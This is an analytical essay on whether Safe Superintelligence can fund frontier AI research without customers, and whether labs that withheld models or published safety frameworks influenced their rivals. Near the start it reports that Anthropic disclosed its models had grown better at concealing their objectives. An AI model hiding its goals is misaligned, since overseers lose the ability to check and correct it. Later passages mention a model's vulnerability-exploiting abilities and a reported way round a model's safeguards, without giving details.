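Anthropic's share offering adds a new kind of investor. A private company can explain a delay in confidence to a few large backers who know it well. Once the public can trade its shares, a six-week delay to a model can move the share price the same day, and employees who argue for the delay may be arguing for something that lowers the value of their own shares. Anthropic's founders and its trust have enough control to ignore the price, but it is unclear whether they will do so repeatedly while staff and customers watch it fall. The offering has also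 helped safety practice in one way, by obliging Anthropic to tell investors in writing that its models had become better at concealing their objectives. It is too early to tell which effect is stronger.

Any lab that thinks the world is safer with it at the frontier could make Anthropic's argument from February, whether or not it sells anything. SSI's founders presumably think this about SSI, or they would not have started it. A pause would also cost SSI money. If it paid a billion dollars a year for its chips, leaving them idle for two weeks would waste about $38 million, though it could use some of them for other experiments. A company with customers could also lose sales, so SSI could afford to wait longer than Anthropic for the same amount of safety.

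## Whether a lab without revenue can pay for frontier research

A lab with no customers can delay release until its system is safe only while somebody else pays for its chips. Defenders of selling products doubt that anyone will pay for long, because frontier research costs more every year. SSI is the best test of their claim so far, since it has raised billions of dollars without selling anything. If they are right, SSI will eventually lose access to highly capable models, which Anthropic considers essential for safety work.

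### What SSI has raised

SSI has had three known investments, and the larger the sum, the weaker the evidence for it. It announced a $1 billion round in September 2024, at a valuation of $5 billion. It never announced the next one, as 智东西's *Ilya获黄仁勋重金押注！10倍算力供给，50亿美金投资在路上了？* (2026) points out. FutureSearch reports that round as $2 billion in April 2025, at a valuation of $32 billion. Sutskever told Patel in November 2025 that SSI had raised $3 billion in all, which matches the total of the two rounds.

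Nvidia's investment of July 2026 is probably larger than those two combined. In their joint announcement, SSI and Nvidia called it "substantial" but gave no sum. The usual figure of $5 billion comes from unnamed sources. Seetharaman (2026), in *Nvidia to invest $5 billion in Ilya Sutskever’s AI startup, source says*, attributes it to one person briefed on the deal. The companies haven't said whether Nvidia will pay it all at once, or how much of it SSI has to spend on Nvidia's chips.

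Published totals for SSI's fundraising differ. The three rounds add up to $8 billion, which is also FutureSearch's figure. Globes gives $7 billion, and SiliconANGLE's *Ilya Sutskever’s Safe Superintelligence gets access to Nvidia's Vera Rubin platform* (2026) gives more than $7 billion, citing the data firm PitchBook. According to 智东西, PitchBook's $7 billion leaves out Nvidia's money, which would make the total about $12 billion. But that would mean SSI raised another $4 billion between November 2025 and July 2026, and none of these outlets describes such a round. The first $3 billion is well supported, a total of $8 billion is likely, and anything higher is guesswork.

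Investors don't seem to have minded that SSI showed the public nothing between raising its first $1 billion and raising another $2 billion about seven months later. If the valuations include the new money, SSI gave up a fifth of the company in the first deal and only a sixteenth in the second.

SSI expects Nvidia's investment to multiply its compute by ten within 12 months, but it hasn't said how much it started with. Before the investment, it relied mainly on Google's chips, as 卜 reports in *前OpenAI首席科学家获英伟达"重仓"，安全超级智能迎来算力飞跃*. FutureSearch's median forecast is that SSI will have 0.25 gigawatts of computing capacity in 2028, measured by the electricity it draws. OpenAI passed that level during 2024 and had 1.9 gigawatts by the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). Newer chips do more with each watt, so this comparison slightly understates SSI's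 2028 capacity. Even so, ten times its old compute would probably leave SSI well below OpenAI's 2025 level.

### Sutskever's arithmetic

Sutskever thinks SSI is less outmatched in research than such figures suggest, because its rivals spend so much of their money and compute on products and split the rest among many projects. He told Patel that the rivals had earmarked even their big loans for inference. He added that a lab trying a different approach doesn't need the largest scale to prove that the approach works.

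He concluded that SSI had enough compute to "convince ourselves and anyone else" that its approach was correct.

Patel replied that, by public estimates, OpenAI alone was spending $5–6 billion a year on experiments, not counting inference. That was about twice what SSI had raised in total. Sutskever didn't dispute the figure but said it was "a question of what you do with it".

Patel's figure was about right for 2024 and too low for 2025. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on compute for research and training in 2024, and a little under $2 billion on inference. The estimate rests on press accounts of documents OpenAI showed investors in September 2024, so it relies on projections for the last quarter. Epoch AI also had to assume that OpenAI was spreading some research costs over two years. For 2025, Epoch AI gives a projection of about $9 billion for research and training.

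Anthropic's published figures combine the cost of research with the cost of serving customers. In *Anthropic's landmark IPO filing shows 12-fold revenue jump, $518B compute bill*, Almazora (2026) reports that compute and infrastructure cost the company $7.33 billion in 2025. If research and training took about 60% of that, as Epoch AI's breakdown of Anthropic's spending implies, they cost about $4.4 billion. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026) reports that expense for the first half of 2026, against revenue of $16.286 billion. Inference has probably taken a growing share as sales have risen, so the table uses a range of 30% to 60% for research's share in 2026.

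| | All compute | Research and training |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | $7 billion | $5 billion |
| OpenAI, 2025 | about $17 billion | $9 billion |
| OpenAI, 2026 | about $50 billion (committed) | $25 billion, if it still spends half on research |
| Anthropic, 2025 | $7.3 billion | about $4.4 billion |
| Anthropic, 2026, at its first-half rate | $18 billion | $5–11 billion |

Sutskever is right that the spending gap shrinks when only research counts, but it remains large. Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up* cites leaked accounts that put OpenAI's total costs for 2025 at $34 billion. Suppose SSI spent $1 billion that year, all of it on research compute. OpenAI's total costs would have been 34 times SSI's, and its research compute would have cost nine times as much as SSI's.

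The trend is worse for SSI than a single year's figures, because the customers who use up a lab's chips also help it get more of them. Between 2024 and 2025, inference grew from about a quarter of OpenAI's compute spending to about half, as Sutskever's argument would predict. But OpenAI's research compute still grew by 80%, because its total compute spending grew so much.

His point about fragmentation is harder to test, because labs don't publish how they divide their research. If OpenAI split $9 billion evenly among nine projects, each would have the same budget as SSI in the example. But if one of them produced a breakthrough, OpenAI could give it the budgets of three others the following month, and SSI doesn't have that extra money.

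### How long the money would last

Nobody outside SSI knows how much it has spent. A generous assumption is that it still has all $8 billion, and a harsher one is that it has spent the first $3 billion and has only Nvidia's reported $5 billion left. The table shows how long each sum would last at three levels of spending on compute, ignoring salaries and any interest SSI earns on its cash.

| SSI's compute spending per year | $5 billion lasts | $8 billion lasts | Share of OpenAI's research compute spending, 2025 | Share, 2026 |
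|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1 billion | 5 years | 8 years | 11% | 4% |
| $3 billion | 1 year 8 months | 2 years 8 months | 33% | 12% |
| $9 billion | under 7 months | under 11 months | 100% | 36% |

A billion dollars a year would rent about 57,000 Nvidia H100 chips around the clock at $2 an hour each, the industry rate that Epoch AI uses. Epoch AI thinks OpenAI trained GPT-4.5, its largest model of early 2025, on 40,000 to 100,000 H100s over three to five and a half months. SSI could therefore afford a training run on about that scale every year and still have months of computing time left for experiments. This would put it roughly two years behind OpenAI in scale, though its research would not necessarily be behind.

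Keeping up is much more expensive than surviving. Spending just a tenth of what OpenAI spends on research compute would cost SSI $2.5 billion in 2026. If OpenAI's budget tripled again, as it did from 2025 to 2026, SSI would need another $7.5 billion in 2027. Even the full $8 billion would run out in under 21 months.

Sutskever forecasts that the work might take 5 to 20 years. If SSI spends $1 billion a year, its money could last until the early part of that range. If it spends enough to stay close to the leaders, it will have to raise more money long before then, probably several times.

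### Proving an idea and building the strongest system

Sutskever had good examples of important ideas that began with very little compute. In 2012, he and his colleagues used two graphics chips to create AlexNet, an image-recognition program that helped start the current boom. "Attention Is All You Need", the 2017 paper that introduced the transformer, the design behind nearly all of today's language models, used no more than 64 chips for any one experiment. He reckoned that this was equivalent to about two modern chips.

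But these are all ideas that worked, and the cost of finding one includes the cost of testing those that failed. Patel asked how SSI would know which of 50 ideas was the next transformer and which would fail at a larger scale. Properly testing all 50 would cost $1 billion if each test cost $20 million, which SSI can afford, but $10 billion if each cost $200 million, which is more than SSI seems to have raised. Patel also said, and Sutskever agreed, that the transformer became the standard only after people had validated it with more and more compute.

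A small experiment can show that an idea is promising, but a lab may have to run larger and larger versions to find out how promising. Much of the big labs' spending on research compute goes to such experiments rather than to final training runs.

There is some evidence that a lab can build a leading model without its largest training run. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI used less compute for the final training of GPT-5 than for that of GPT-4.5. However, it thought GPT-5 had probably taken more compute overall, including experiments, and it expected OpenAI's next flagship model to need a larger run again.

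Sutskever acknowledged to Patel that much more compute helps a lab that wants to build "the absolutely best system", especially when every lab is using the same methods. SSI intends to build a superintelligence, so it can't stop at proving that its ideas work. It seems to have reached the building stage in July 2026, when it posted that "our research is worth scaling", as Dina reported. Sutskever commented, "Time to scale that SSI."

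A better method could make up for a smaller budget, but only until rivals learn about it. Epoch AI points out that if most of the cost of a new model is exploration, a competitor that learns what worked could get the same results for a fraction of the price. SSI could therefore save money when it follows other labs, but it risks losing its advantage when it leads.

Suppose SSI has proved its idea, and turning it into a very powerful system would take $9 billion of compute. At $3 billion a year, SSI would need three years and more money than it has. If OpenAI put half of its 2026 research compute into the same idea, it would need less than nine months. OpenAI would finish first if it learned the idea at any point in the first 27 months or so. (In reality, engineering problems would slow both labs, and some steps have to follow one another however many chips a lab has.)

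SSI's secrecy has a financial purpose as well as a scientific one. The company has to keep its best idea private for years while raising money for computing power from investors who will want to see the idea first.

### Who pays when customers don't

Customers began to cover the cost of frontier research later than the case for selling products implies. Anthropic's 2025 revenue of nearly $4.6 billion covered little more than a third of its operating expenses, according to Almazora's figures. OpenAI's $13 billion covered a similar share of its costs. Investors had to cover most of the rest. But in the first half of 2026, Anthropic's revenue was nearly twice its compute bill, and Mowshowitz estimates that its cash flow for those six months was positive, at $3.9 billion.

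So a lab could be at the frontier in 2025 even though its customers paid for less than half of its work. Those customers also helped it raise the rest. In May 2026 Anthropic announced a $65 billion funding round, according to Sacra, a firm that researches private companies. That is about eight times the total SSI is thought to have raised. Investors in Anthropic could look at its very fast sales growth, while investors in SSI had to judge Sutskever and whatever he was willing to show them.

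Venture capital firms, which provided most of SSI's first $3 billion, want their shares to become more valuable. That could happen without SSI selling a product, since a larger company could buy the lab. Meta reportedly tried to do so in June 2025, and SSI turned it down.

#### Donors

OpenAI first tried to fund its research with donations. Its backers pledged $1 billion when it began in 2015, but OpenAI later said that donors gave only about $135 million. By 2019 it expected to need billions of dollars for compute and staff. That year it created a for-profit arm so that it could offer investors a return, capped for the earliest investors at 100 times their money.

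Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI a few months later and gained an important user for its Azure cloud business, where OpenAI would do its computing. Contrary Research quotes Oren Etzioni, who then ran the nonprofit Allen Institute for AI, as saying, "Obviously when you get [$1 billion] you have to generate a return." Within a year of the investment, OpenAI was selling access to its GPT-3 model. Sutskever was OpenAI's chief scientist throughout, so he knows how quickly a research lab can start selling products once it needs a lot of computing power.

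Donations look even less adequate now. If OpenAI uses about a billion dollars' worth of compute a week in 2026, all the money its early donors gave would pay for about one day of it.

#### A parent company

DeepMind is the best precedent for SSI. Google bought the London lab in 2014 and for nine years paid for research that rarely became products DeepMind sold to the public. The lab built AlphaGo, which beat the best human Go players, and AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins. Its revenue came from other companies in Google's group. DeepMind lost about £477 million in 2019, according to its British accounts, and its parent company wrote off £1.1 billion that the lab owed.

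In return, Google got some of the most sought-after scientists in the field and first use of the research, including software that cut the energy used to cool its data centres. DeepMind's founders negotiated for years for more independence, without success.

In April 2023, a few months after ChatGPT had become a threat to Google's search business, Google merged DeepMind with its other main AI lab, Google Brain. The combined lab built the Gemini models that Google now sells. Until then, DeepMind had stayed near the frontier for nine years with hardly any customers of its own, which is strong evidence against the claim that a lab has to sell products. But Google funded DeepMind with enormous profits from its other businesses, and it wanted products as soon as those businesses were at risk.

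Frontier research was much cheaper in 2019. DeepMind's loss that year was equivalent to roughly $600 million, and OpenAI may spend 40 times that on research compute in 2026.

#### Governments

Governments pay for expensive research that nobody expects to sell. CERN, the European physics laboratory, gets more than a billion Swiss francs a year from its member states, so public funders can manage an annual budget of $1 billion. But governments have spent far less on computers for AI research. Britain's Isambard-AI, one of the most powerful public machines in Europe, cost £225 million and has 5,448 Nvidia chips, about a tenth as many as SSI could rent for $1 billion a year.

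Public funders usually want many researchers to share the machine and publish their results. Isambard-AI's users, for example, have to apply for time on it. SSI would find this difficult because it relies on keeping its methods private. A government might accept secrecy in exchange for control, as it does with weapons research, but SSI would then have replaced commercial pressure with pressure from a military that feared falling behind a foreign rival.

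#### Chipmakers

A chipmaker may be the most natural backer for a lab without products, because it can make money from the lab before the lab has revenue. Almazora reports that the chipmaker AMD has agreed to buy up to $5 billion of Anthropic's stock and to supply Anthropic with computing capacity that the companies expect to be worth more than $20 billion. At those figures, AMD would collect at least four dollars in sales for every dollar it invested.

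SSI couldn't afford a ratio like that, but Nvidia gets other things from their deal. It has won over a famous researcher whose lab had mostly used Google's chips. SiliconANGLE notes that Google's parent company, Alphabet, is also an investor in SSI. SSI will also help Nvidia develop its current and future computing platforms. 卜 sees the same strategy in Nvidia's March 2026 investment in Thinking Machines Lab, founded by OpenAI's former technology chief, Mira Murati. In July, that lab released its first model trained on Nvidia hardware.

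Nvidia looked at SSI's research before it invested, so the deal is the best evidence that SSI can persuade a well-informed outsider without releasing anything. It doesn't prove that the research is good, because Nvidia had other reasons to invest, and $5 billion is a small sum for a company that earned 13 times as much in a single quarter that autumn. Nvidia has no obvious reason to push SSI towards a product, but it does benefit if SSI trains larger models sooner, because that takes more chips.

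#### Lenders

A lack of sales probably hurts a lab most when it tries to borrow. By September 2026 Anthropic had committed to spend at least $518 billion on computing over the next decade, about 65 times everything SSI is thought to have raised. According to Epoch AI, labs can build on this scale without having the cash first because large investors lend the money for the hardware and the lab promises to make payments on it for years. Suppliers such as Google and Broadcom, which profit from the sale, take on part of the risk so that the lenders will accept the lab's promise.

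Epoch AI concludes that financing is unlikely to be what immediately limits how fast frontier labs add compute. It bases this conclusion on Anthropic, whose customers give lenders some reason to expect to be paid. Nvidia could guarantee loans to SSI in the same way, but it would have to take on nearly all of the risk itself because SSI has no revenue to repay them.

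## Whether holding back or taking part does more to change rivals

SSI's rivals will keep building however long its money lasts. Sutskever expects several superintelligences to arrive at about the same time, so he needs other labs to be careful too. Defenders of selling products think a lab can make its rivals more careful only by competing in the market. Labs have tried both holding back and taking part since 2019.

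It is hard to tell whether one lab's behavior changed another's. If one lab restrains itself and another does the same a month later, the second may have copied the first, planned the same thing independently, or yielded to pressure from the same government. There are only a handful of cases, and nobody can observe how 2022 would have gone if one lab had behaved differently. But the order of events rules out some explanations, and in a few cases people have said why they acted.

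### GPT-2

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that wrote unusually fluent text. OpenAI held back the full version because it feared people would use the model to produce deceptive or abusive writing in bulk. It first released a version about a twelfth of the size, then larger ones in May and August, and the full model in November.

By August OpenAI had spoken to more than five groups that had reproduced GPT-2. But some developers of similar models also held back. In May Hugging Face, a company that distributes AI models, built a demonstration using GPT-2 and decided not to release the large version. Researchers at the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI withheld the largest versions of Grover, their own text generator. According to OpenAI, both teams had explicitly adopted an approach like its own. In August the start-up AI21 Labs released only a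 small version of its model, which it said was the same size as the versions of Grover and GPT-2 already public.

So labs do sometimes copy restraint, and a lab can set the example without having customers, as OpenAI did before it sold any models. But OpenAI did need publicity, so it published a paper, explained what worried it, let people try a smaller model, and talked to groups that had built copies. It found those conversations difficult because they required discussing proprietary systems candidly, and it often didn't know whom to approach.

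OpenAI's example had less effect on what people built than on what they released. That August, Nvidia trained a GPT-2 model more than five times the size of OpenAI's largest. The same month, two recent graduates of Brown University published their own full-size copy. OpenAI acknowledged in November that others had released larger models, but it finished its staged release to give other developers a complete test case.

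OpenAI had seen no strong evidence of misuse by then. The delay may have helped, or GPT-2 may never have been very dangerous. OpenAI is the main source for why the others held back. Most of them were academics or small companies that gave up little by waiting, so the case doesn't show whether a lab would wait if doing so might cost it billions.

### The chatbots that Google and Anthropic kept back

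Google had a capable chatbot well before ChatGPT. Daniel De Freitas, an engineer at the company, started it as a side project around 2018 and called it Meena. Google described it in a research paper in 2020 but wouldn't let the public use it. Fox Business' *How Google became cautious of AI and gave Microsoft an opening* reports that the team asked for at least a limited release, and that executives refused because the chatbot didn't meet the company's principles on safety and fairness. Google renamed the system LaMDA and showed two prerecorded conversations with it in 2021. It considered releasing a version in May 2022 but decided against it after one of its engineers concluded that LaMDA was sentient.

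Google had reasons besides safety to hold back. Current and former employees said that executives worried about the company's reputation and its search-advertising business, which brought in most of its parent's revenue of nearly $283 billion in 2022. In December 2022, Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, and its head of AI, Jeff Dean, told staff that the company had to move "conservatively" because of "reputational risk", according to The Independent's *Google is not releasing its AI bot competitor to ChatGPT*. For several years, having customers gave Google a reason to wait, whereas SSI's founders think customers make a lab less careful.

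Google's rivals released chatbots while it held back. De Freitas and Noam Shazeer, a colleague who had helped invent the transformer, left Google in late 2021 because they were frustrated that they couldn't release their work. Shazeer later said they had decided "we'd probably have more luck launching stuff as a startup". Their company, Character, released its chatbots the following year, and OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022.

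ChatGPT's success reportedly set off a "code red" at Google, whose search business had made it cautious but now gave it a reason to hurry. On February 6, 2023, less than ten weeks after ChatGPT launched, Google announced a test version of Bard, a chatbot built on LaMDA (Fortune, 2023). Google said it wanted testers to have Bard even if it wasn't perfect.

The Free Press Journal's *Google Created ChatGPT-Like Tech First But Held Back, Says Sundar Pichai* (2026) quotes Pichai defending Google's delay in releasing its chatbot on grounds of quality and safety, because the early system could still give dangerous or inconsistent answers. That may well be true, but the delay had no visible effect on anyone else's standards. Google had published much of the research behind the chatbot, so rivals could build their own.

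Anthropic held back more quietly. It trained the first version of Claude in the spring of 2022 and used it for safety research. In 2023 it explained that it didn't want to speed up progress in AI capabilities and tried to be careful even about demonstrations. Amodei was blunter on a podcast in early 2026. According to NDTV, he said Anthropic had feared that a release would "kick off an arms race" and leave too little time to build such systems safely. The company released Claude in March 2023, after ChatGPT had started the race anyway.

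Amodei called the decision "very commercially expensive" and said Anthropic had probably lost the lead in consumer AI because of it, but he thought "probably the world gained a few months". That is about the most it could have gained, because if Claude had been ready for the public in June 2022, it would have come out only five months before ChatGPT. His estimate also assumes that Claude would have become popular as ChatGPT did, and the extra months helped only if somebody used them to work on safety.

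Anthropic couldn't have set much of an example by holding back its model in 2022, because few people knew it had anything to release. The most a lab can do by holding back in private is avoid provoking its rivals, and even that might fail if a rival hears about the model and fears coming second.

For much of 2022, two companies held back chatbots that might have started the boom, and a third company's launch ended their restraint. No other event in this history changed rivals' behaviour so quickly, and there is unusually good evidence that the launch caused the change. Amodei says Anthropic felt free to release Claude because the arms race had begun, and Google dropped a caution it had just defended to its own staff. So a lab can certainly influence its rivals by taking part, but in this case it made them hurry.

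### Claude Mythos Preview

On April 7, 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and said it would not release the model publicly until it had safeguards for the most dangerous abilities. The model had found flaws in every major operating system and web browser, including one that had gone unnoticed for 27 years. According to Axios' *Anthropic holds Mythos model due to hacking risks* (2026), the model also reproduced vulnerabilities and showed how to exploit them on the first attempt in 83% of cases. Anthropic gave more than 40 organisations access so they could secure their own software. Eleven large companies, including Apple, Google and JPMorgan Chase, joined a programme called Project Glasswing.

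The release was narrow, but Anthropic still planned to charge for it. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing*, participants would pay $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens (tokens are the fragments of text a model reads and writes), although Anthropic promised up to $100 million in credits to cover their use during the preview.

The public got a version, Fable 5, nine weeks later. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reports that Fable 5 passed risky requests on subjects such as hacking and biology to the weaker Claude Opus 4.8. A small group of defenders and infrastructure companies got Mythos 5, the same underlying model with some safeguards lifted.

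OpenAI also limited access to its best hacking models that spring, so Anthropic's example could appear to have worked. Built In's *What Is Claude Mythos and Why Is Anthropic Restricting Access?* describes OpenAI as following "the same playbook", even though Altman had called Anthropic's limited release "fear-based marketing".

The dates suggest that OpenAI wasn't simply copying Anthropic. On February 5, OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) announced a scheme for vetting security researchers, two months before anyone outside a small circle could use Anthropic's Mythos. On the day of Anthropic's announcement, a source told Axios that OpenAI was already finishing a similar model and would give it only to a few companies. A week later, OpenAI offered vetted users GPT-5.4-Cyber, a version of its model that refuses fewer security requests, and opened the wider scheme to thousands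 of individuals. OpenAI's *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) objected to any attempt to "centrally decide who gets to defend themselves", which reads like a criticism of Anthropic's handpicked list.

The two companies had also restricted different things. Anthropic kept a whole model from the public, while OpenAI released GPT-5.5 to everyone with strict guardrails and restricted only a version with fewer guardrails. In June Anthropic moved to a similar arrangement. If either company copied the other, Anthropic more likely copied OpenAI, judging by the dates. But Anthropic had said in April that it hoped to release models of this class widely eventually, so it may have arrived at this arrangement independently. The announcement may still have strengthened OpenAI's resolve to keep its own restrictions.

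Anthropic's restraint also didn't give it, or the people repairing software, much of a lead. Logan Graham, who runs the Anthropic team that looks for dangerous abilities in its models, expected other companies to release similar models in 6 to 18 months. Just over three weeks later, the UK's AI Security Institute reported that GPT-5.5 had completed a simulated 32-step attack on a company in 2 of 10 attempts. Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026) noted that Mythos Preview had completed it in 3 of 10. That difference is too small to rank the two models. OpenAI had almost certainly trained GPT-5.5 before it heard that Anthropic was holding Mythos back, so the result doesn't show whether a public example could slow a rival's training.

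It's hard to say how much the restriction cost Anthropic. The company gave up nine weeks of general sales of its best model while OpenAI was selling GPT-5.5, but Graham said Anthropic had never formally planned to make this version generally available. Being selective may even have helped sales. Organisations spent two months lobbying for access, according to Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026), and Fable 5 then went on sale at twice the price of Anthropic's Opus models. The episode is therefore weaker evidence that a lab will accept a large loss for safety, though it doesn't show that Altman was right about the motive, since a dangerous model would attract the same interest.

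### What the government decided

Later that summer the US government imposed limits of its own, and it is easy to confuse them with the labs' restraint.

| Dates in 2026 | Model | Who could use it | Who chose the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 7 to early June | Claude Mythos Preview | Over 40 organisations, later over 200 | Anthropic, with pressure from the White House |
| From May 7 | GPT-5.5-Cyber | Vetted defenders of critical infrastructure | OpenAI |
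| June 12 to 30 | Claude Fable 5 | Nobody | US government, by order |
| June 12 to 26 | Claude Mythos 5 | Nobody | US government, by order |
| June 26 to July 8 | GPT-5.6 | About 20 organisations at first | OpenAI, at the government's request |

By the end, even Anthropic's restriction wasn't entirely its own decision. In late April the company wanted to give about 70 more organisations access to Mythos. The White House objected because of security concerns and doubts that Anthropic had enough compute, according to The Next Web's *White House opposes Anthropic’s plan to expand Mythos access to 70 companies*. Anthropic replied that compute was "not a constraint", according to Axios' *Washington has a new Anthropic problem* (2026). Anthropic widened access in early June, after about a month in which the government wanted a shorter list than the company did.

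The government forced the June shutdown. Three days after Fable 5 came out, it barred foreign nationals, including those on Anthropic's staff, from using Fable 5 or Mythos 5. Anthropic said it could comply only by turning both models off for everyone. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company wrote that officials seemed worried about a way round the model's safeguards, and that the demonstration it had seen turned up only minor flaws that other public models could also find. Mythos 5 returned for about 100 companies and federal agencies on June 26, according to *GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo*, and Fortune (2026) reported that Fable 5 returned a few days later.

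OpenAI wrote in *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) that it agreed to limit GPT-5.6 because the government asked, and that this kind of process should not become "the long-term default". The administration had just forced a competitor's models offline, so it didn't need to issue an order. Whether OpenAI complied willingly or under pressure, the delay is not evidence that it was following Anthropic.

Anthropic may have influenced OpenAI indirectly, by alarming the US government. In *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model*, Roytburg and Nolan (2026) trace the government's concern to the hacking abilities of Mythos and OpenAI's own cyber model. They quote Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, who says the United States has had an "informal" licensing regime since Mythos. If Ball is right, the Mythos announcement changed the government's behaviour more than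 it changed OpenAI's, and the government then restrained both companies. But it was the model's ability that alarmed officials, and they might have reacted even more strongly if Anthropic had put it on sale.

The government also treated similar models differently. On June 22 OpenAI updated GPT-5.5-Cyber, which scored 85.6% on a test of reproducing known software flaws, against 83.8% for Mythos 5. Axios' *White House quiet on OpenAI's Mythos-like model* (2026) pointed out that OpenAI's release met no visible resistance while Anthropic's models were still offline. Personality clashes with Anthropic reportedly played a part. Anthropic's restraint was the most public since GPT-2, but another lab could easily conclude from how it was treated that it is unwise to tell the world how dangerous a new model is.

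### How safety frameworks spread

Written safety frameworks have spread much further than any lab's decision to withhold a model. Anthropic published the first one, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. OpenAI followed that December and Google DeepMind in May 2024. Later that month, at a summit in Seoul, sixteen companies promised to test their models for severe risks and put the necessary safeguards in place. By then, only Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had published detailed policies, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2024).

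METR is a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities. A later edition of its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* counted twenty signatories, twelve of which had published frameworks. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists six that had published nothing, including Mistral, MiniMax and Zhipu (now Z.ai). Of the remaining two, IBM had summarised its existing practices and Samsung had covered only AI that runs on its devices.

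In its February 2026 announcement, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Anthropic said that its policy "did encourage" other companies to adopt similar frameworks, and that OpenAI and Google DeepMind did so within months. It also said that the principles behind these voluntary policies helped shape California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the European Union's code of practice for AI models. Williams and Freund, who don't work for Anthropic, also say that it was the first to adopt such a framework, that eleven companies followed, and that the frameworks became a foundation for regulation.

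That establishes the order of events, but Anthropic wasn't working alone. METR, then called ARC Evals, helped it develop the policy and, in the same month, published its own description of what such a policy should contain. The British government asked leading labs to publish their safety policies before its summit at Bletchley Park that November, so OpenAI had a reason to write one even without Anthropic's example. The Seoul promise came next, and nine of the twelve companies published their frameworks only after that summit. I think Anthropic's example mattered most to the first two followers, and governments did more to get the rest to publish.

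Anthropic's sales had little to do with other labs adopting safety frameworks. Claude had been on the market for six months when Anthropic published its policy, and by Amodei's account the company had already given up the lead in consumer AI. OpenAI was losing few, if any, customers to Anthropic because of that policy. If customers had been demanding frameworks, Mistral, MiniMax and Zhipu should have felt the pressure too, since all three sell models. Magic, a coding start-up, published a framework in 2024, when it reportedly had no revenue.

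Still, METR couldn't have done this by itself. It could describe a good policy, as it still does in *Published company policies*, which offers two example frameworks, one of them written for developers below the frontier. But METR had no frontier model to apply a policy to. A developer that had one needed to go first and show that a company could make such promises and keep working. To do that, Anthropic needed a frontier model, which SSI hopes to have, and it needed to publish its promises, which SSI could do now.

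Having customers probably did help the safeguards spread. Anthropic says some other companies have adopted bioweapons filters similar to those in its ASL-3 protections. A lab with no users could design such a filter, but it couldn't show a competitor that customers would tolerate it.

Twelve companies have frameworks, but this does not mean the frameworks made them careful. METR warns that listing a framework does not endorse its substance, and some labs have since loosened theirs. If labs copied Anthropic in making commitments, they may also copy it in withdrawing some. Williams and Freund worry that other companies will use Anthropic's February rewrite as an excuse to weaken their own commitments.

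A framework seems to have slowed a competitor in one case, when OpenAI paused training for two weeks over Astra in the summer of 2026. If OpenAI wrote its framework partly because Anthropic had written one, Anthropic's example helped to stop a rival's training nearly three years later. Withholding GPT-2, LaMDA, Claude or Mythos never helped to do that. Neither link is certain, because OpenAI might have written a framework anyway, and it might have paused without one.

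### What SSI's silence has changed

To copy SSI's restraint, a rival would need to know that SSI has something worth releasing and is withholding it for safety. OpenAI made both points clear about its own work in 2019, as Anthropic did in April 2026. SSI has made neither clear, so its example gives other labs very little to follow.

SSI could still do some good by not provoking its rivals, as Anthropic tried to do in 2022 when it held back a product that might have started a race. But the leading labs now release stronger models every few months, so one fewer launch hardly reduces the pressure on them. A launch by SSI might matter more if it revealed a new method that everyone else rushed to copy. In that case, keeping its research secret does more good than not selling a product.

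SSI's example also does not seem to have prompted Amodei's call for a slower pace in 2026. The reasons he gave came from labs building and using very capable models.

SSI's silence could even make other labs less willing to wait. Suppose Anthropic is ready to train a highly capable model and believes SSI might be a few months behind. Anthropic's two promises to delay depend on evidence that its competitors are either well behind or careful. SSI publishes too little to show either, so neither promise would require Anthropic to wait.

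This matters only if Anthropic regards SSI as a serious competitor, and even then Anthropic would be free to pause. But SSI could remove the problem by letting METR or another outsider measure its systems' capabilities and publish the results. If SSI were far behind, Anthropic would have one less rival to worry about. Other labs might hurry if SSI were close, as they did after ChatGPT, but they would at least be reacting to measured capabilities rather than rumours.

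SSI has probably had more influence on investors, although that is hard to show too. The year after SSI's first $1 billion round, Thinking Machines Lab raised about $2 billion before it had released anything. SSI's example may have encouraged those investors, but they could also have backed the lab's founder, Mira Murati, for her record at OpenAI, as others had backed Sutskever for his. If SSI did make this kind of funding easier, the effect on safety could go either way, because more labs could work without customers for a while, but more labs would also be trying to build very powerful AI.

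Thinking Machines Lab has since begun releasing models, so if it was following SSI's example, it didn't follow it for long.

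## Whether a system can be made safe before the public uses it

SSI can carry out its plan only if it can tell that its system is safe before outsiders use it. Defenders of iterative deployment doubt that any lab can do this. They think a lab discovers many of a system's faults only when people use it, so a lab that relies on private tests will eventually release a system with faults it never found.

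### The case for learning from use

OpenAI has made this argument since before SSI existed. In *Planning for AGI and beyond* (2023), it wrote that things which seem right in theory often turn out strangely in practice. It therefore planned to release weaker systems first, to avoid having only one chance to get a powerful system right and to give people and governments time to adapt.

In *How we think about safety and alignment* (March 2025), OpenAI wrote that it had once expected AGI to arrive in a sudden jump, but now expected a series of systems, each somewhat more useful than the last. A lab that expects a jump has to treat each system with far more caution than its abilities seem to warrant, which was how OpenAI explained its handling of GPT-2. If progress is gradual, the best way to learn what might go wrong with the next system is to study the current one in use.

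SSI can also build a series of systems and study each one privately, but it would miss anything the public would have found that its own staff did not.

Patel told Sutskever that he couldn't name another field of engineering in which people made the product safer mainly by thinking about it. Aircraft crash far less often per mile than they did decades ago, and bugs are much harder to find in Linux, the free operating system that runs most of the world's servers. He thinks both improved mostly because people used them, noticed failures and corrected them.

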